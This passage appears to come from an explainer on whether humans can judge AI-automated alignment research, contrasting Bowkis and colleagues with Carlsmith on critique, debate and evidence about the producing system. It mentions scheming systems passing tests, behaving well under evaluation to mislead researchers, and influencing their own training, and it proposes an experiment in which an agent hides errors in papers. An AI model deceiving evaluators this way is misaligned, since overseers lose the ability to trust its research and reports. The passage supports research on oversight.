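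A critique of the whole collection could do better, because the critic could point out that all ten papers rely on the same theory. The judge could confirm this by reading the ten methods sections. The judge still wouldn't know whether the theory is right, but would know to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on it. Another test that depends on the theory would lower the risk only from 2.46% to 2.45%, while a test that a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing whether or not the theory is right would lower it to about 1.2%.

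Shared assumptions are often harder to spot. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can depend on a common factor even if no two papers in it seem related. The connections between papers can also change. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out could fail at once. A critic built on the same model as the researchers may accept their shared assumption without mentioning it.

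This is also why Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods can assess a whole body of research. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so a judge can reject it by finding one bad step. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings, and someone has to work out how the uncertainties are related. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from forecasting and from engineering, where safety specialists have proposed diagrams showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

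### Can empirical research help people judge the rest?

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge much of alignment research about as well as they judge other experimental science. They could automate that research first, then use it to find better ways to judge conceptual work, such as overall safety strategies. AI agents could run many experiments on critiques, debate and other ways to help people judge research, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For example, the agents could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods catch them, or forecast the future of a simulated society and then run the simulation to check the forecast.

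On this view, one-round critique is one of the methods to test, and people don't need to know in advance how well it works. Carlsmith accepts that such help may have limits. He doubts that a huge team of untrained workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they listened to AI systems debate it.

He therefore also wants evidence about the system that produced the research. People often trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Researchers could study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, or look for signs of its motives in its internal workings. Such evidence could make up for some critiques that nobody can confirm, but a scheming system might behave well during the tests to mislead the researchers.

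Anthropic's results support the first part of this plan more than the rest. The agents improved scores, but experimental science also requires deciding what a result means and which experiment is worth doing next. Even if agents could do that, they would still have to show that better experiments on critiques lead to better judgments of conceptual work.

Carlsmith also disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much conceptual work is needed. He acknowledges that people have to make conceptual judgments to combine many experiments into an accurate estimate of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that they can do this without much AI help for a system at the level of human experts. Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go catastrophically wrong even when every experiment is sound, and automation would give people many more experiments to combine.

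Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether critics help. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. To test critiques on the harder problem, the first team could give all the papers the same false assumption. Some judges would get a critique of each paper, and others a single critique of the whole collection. Because the researchers would know that the assumption was false, they could compare how accurately the two groups of judges estimate the risk.
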